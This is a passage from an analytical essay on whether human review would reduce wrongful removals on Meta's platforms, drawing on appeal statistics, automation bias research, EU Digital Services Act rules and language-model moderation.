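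Other research favours people, but its evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested language models on a human-curated collection of hate speech, stereotypes, sexism and other harmful content. It found weaknesses in the models and recommended human oversight. But a test that treats human judgements as the correct answers can't show that people are more accurate, and the models tested are now more than a year old. *MoMoE* (2025) cites findings that human judgement is often better in tasks that depend heavily on context, but those findings date from 2019 and 2020, before platforms could use today's language models.

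When Meta cut back its automated scanning in January 2025, Kaplan wrote that using such systems to look for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that errors then fell. But Meta didn't have people check the posts that software had stopped scanning, so errors may have fallen simply because the company removed less. The change supports restraint in moderation but provides little evidence about the effect of human review.

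### Do reviewers simply agree with the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had missed, and followed its advice when it was wrong. Researchers have found the same bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

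These studies are not about content moderation, but moderators' working conditions make the bias likely. A reviewer who has 14 seconds for a post and sees the label "terrorism, 97%" has little reason to look for another explanation. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, notes that heavy workloads can also lead moderators to rely on mental shortcuts.

It might help if Meta hid the software's score until the reviewer had made a decision, or showed the reviewer the best argument for leaving the post up. For the announcement, that argument might be "The author may be reporting an arrest." *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) offers some support for the second idea. In that experiment, an AI model gave participants supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback. How much the feedback helped depended on its type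 and on how actively participants engaged with it. However, the participants were contributing to community moderation and had no queue of removals to clear, so a reviewer with a quota might ignore the counterargument.

Even expert reviewers with more time may make little difference. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The board randomly picked 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often the appeal court later sent those cases back.

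Reviewers also disagree about what a rule means, and their training affects how they interpret it. In late 2025, the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If such changes can raise a measurement by about half, two teams could easily reach different decisions on the same borderline post.

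Outside reviewers disagree with Meta even more often, at least in the cases that reach them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions against the platforms' own rules, disagreed with 187 (55%) of the 341 Facebook removals it was able to examine in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Across all the platforms it covers, it also disagreed with 22 of 36 removals under policies on dangerous organisations. Most people probably take a dispute to an outside body only when they feel strongly that they are right, so these shares would be much lower for ordinary removals.

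The same reviewers also disagreed with platforms in 63% of disputes about posts that had stayed up. More careful review would therefore remove some additional posts as well as restore others. That might satisfy Indian officials who want both fewer mistakes and faster action on harmful content, but it might not satisfy a party that expects human review to protect all its posts.

### Why is the share of successful appeals not the error rate?

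Facebook users in the EU complained about 2.25 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 posts after complaints. That is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the 23.8 million removals. The table shows the same shares for several policies, calculated from Meta's figures.

| Policy | Removals made by software | Complaints that led to restoration | Restored posts as a share of removals |
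|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 41% | 6.9% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All policies | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

The 35% figure probably overstates the share of removals that were mistakes, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to complain. Many people don't appeal, and Meta can reject a good appeal, as it did with the Urdu newspaper, so 3.3% is probably too low.

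In the dangerous organisations category, Meta removed 511,211 posts, received 86,075 complaints and restored 35,083 posts. About 7% of the removals were wrong if every uncontested removal was correct, but 41% were wrong if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that successful appeals are still useful as a minimum. Let *R* be the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal, *ε* the share of those reversals that didn't correct a real mistake, and *F* the total number of wrongful removals. Then

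*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

In one example, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. If it promised to keep its error rate below 3%, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals restored content that had been correctly removed. This holds no matter who appeals, because the mistakes corrected on appeal are a minimum for the total number of mistakes. If few people appeal, that minimum is low but still valid.

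The formula works only if the reversals belong to the same group of removals. The table doesn't meet this condition, because some complaints and restorations concern posts that Meta removed in an earlier period. Meta's "automation overturn rate" does, because it is the share of automatic removals and other actions from January to June 2025 that Meta had reversed by the end of July. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1%.

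For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate varied widely by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. The rate for every language was above the overall rate, probably because the overall rate includes spam and fake accounts, which Meta seldom restores. Meta warns that some restored posts had been removed correctly, and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. But even if half the restored Italian posts had broken the rules, at least 11.5% of the automatic removals in Italian would have been mistakes.

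A low rate doesn't prove that the software is accurate, since users may not have appealed or Meta may have rejected their appeals. Irish had a rate of only 6.3%, but Meta listed no Irish-speaking reviewers. A similar table for Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali and Tamil would show where Meta's software makes many mistakes, but it couldn't show that the software works well in the languages with low rates.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is closer to what the officials wanted to know. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one in eleven Facebook removals worldwide was a mistake by Meta's own standards. These figures are far more informative than Meta's statement that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, but they combine decisions by people and software.

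The EU also requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists Facebook's precision for the second half of 2025 as 96% and its recall as 52%, which means that its systems caught only about half of the violations. The difference between 96% for software and 91% overall doesn't show that people make more mistakes, because the figures cover different regions and periods, and Meta may have calculated them differently. A 4.1% overturn rate leaves 95.9%, so the EU figure may simply be the share of automatic removals that Meta didn't reverse.

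The table partly supports the officials' view that software makes more mistakes. Complaints about violence and bullying, where people made most of the removals, succeeded much less often than complaints about nudity, where software made nearly all of them. But the lower success rate may have other causes, since a second reviewer may have repeated the first one's mistake and a threat is harder to judge than a nude photo. Spam also doesn't fit the pattern, because software made 99% of those removals and Meta restored only 1% of the posts.

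### What has a legal duty changed in Europe?

Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide nearly every case within their scope unless the law requires human review or oversight. One law that does is the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

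The duty is much narrower than the wide version of India's request, because software can still make the initial removal, as it did in 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU. "Supervise" also allows software to do most of the work on a complaint. Meta's median time for deciding complaints on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, which seems fast if people were reading them carefully. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that people who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Such a system would be illegal in the EU if no qualified person supervised it.

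Meta restores many posts after complaints in the EU, but that doesn't show that Article 20(6) is the reason. The company restored posts on appeal before the Act, and it doesn't publish comparable figures for a similar country without the duty. A high success rate also isn't unique to Meta. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 42% of appeals from Tumblr users in the EU in the second half of 2025.

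Article 17 requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for a restriction and, where applicable, to disclose the use of automation. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram submitted about 237 million statements for actions they took on their own initiative under their terms. Trujillo and colleagues found that the two platforms labeled no decisions as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated even though it often acted almost instantly. Meta may count a match as partly human because a reviewer once approved the original entry in the bank, but this is a guess. European users can't rely on the label to learn whether a person saw the post.

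Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide, too long for most news posts. In 72% of its decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content. Its rulings are not binding. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions from outside bodies, 295 of which reversed Meta. Meta reported carrying out the decision in 32% of disputes. Such bodies may reveal patterns that Meta misses, but they correct very few posts compared with the 786,034 that Meta restored after complaints.

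The EU is a more useful comparison for India's takedown notices. EU authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders against allegedly illegal content in those six months, about as many as the links Indian agencies send to all platforms in a day. Meta says it first checks the content in an EU order against its own rules, then reviews whether the order is valid. It took a median of 16.2 hours to act, more than five times India's deadline.

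Users in the EU sent Facebook nearly 654,000 complaints about illegal content in six months, or about 3,600 a day. Meta says people process all of them, although it applies the original reviewer's decision to duplicates. About one in five led Meta to remove or restrict something. These complaints come from the public and don't carry the authority of a police order, but they show that Meta can have people assess more legal claims a day than India's 1,950 links, and reject most of those claims.

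### Would a current model do better than a hurried reviewer?

A language model would probably judge many posts better than a human reviewer. It can read the whole caption and the written rule in a few seconds, and it doesn't get tired. Meta's newer systems beat people in its early tests on sexual solicitation. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. According to EMARKETER, the company uses them to remove clearly harmless posts from review queues, which gives reviewers more time for the rest. If Meta had to replace such a model with reviewers who have 14 seconds per post, wrongful takedowns could well increase.

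But this evidence comes from Meta and concerns sexual content, which reviewers can often judge without knowing Indian politics. The fall in nudity also means only that people see less violating content, which Meta could achieve by removing more posts, including more legitimate ones. Neither result shows how well the models handle posts such as a Punjabi news report about separatists.

A model's mistakes can also be more uniform than people's. Reviewers who make random errors will get some copies of a post right, but a model that misclassifies a kind of news report may remove it every time, much as the matching bank did with the Colombian cartoon. Internal checks may not reveal the problem. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, appeal reviewers and auditors all apply a policy wrongly in the same way, few appeals will succeed and the audits will still look good.

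Meta would probably prevent more mistakes by letting a current model make the first decision and giving human reviewers several minutes for each post that users contest, without showing them the model's score. Those reviewers would need the authority to restore the post, remove a bad entry from the media-matching bank, and report a bad rule. A reviewer with that authority could have ended the removals of the Colombian cartoon after the first successful appeal.
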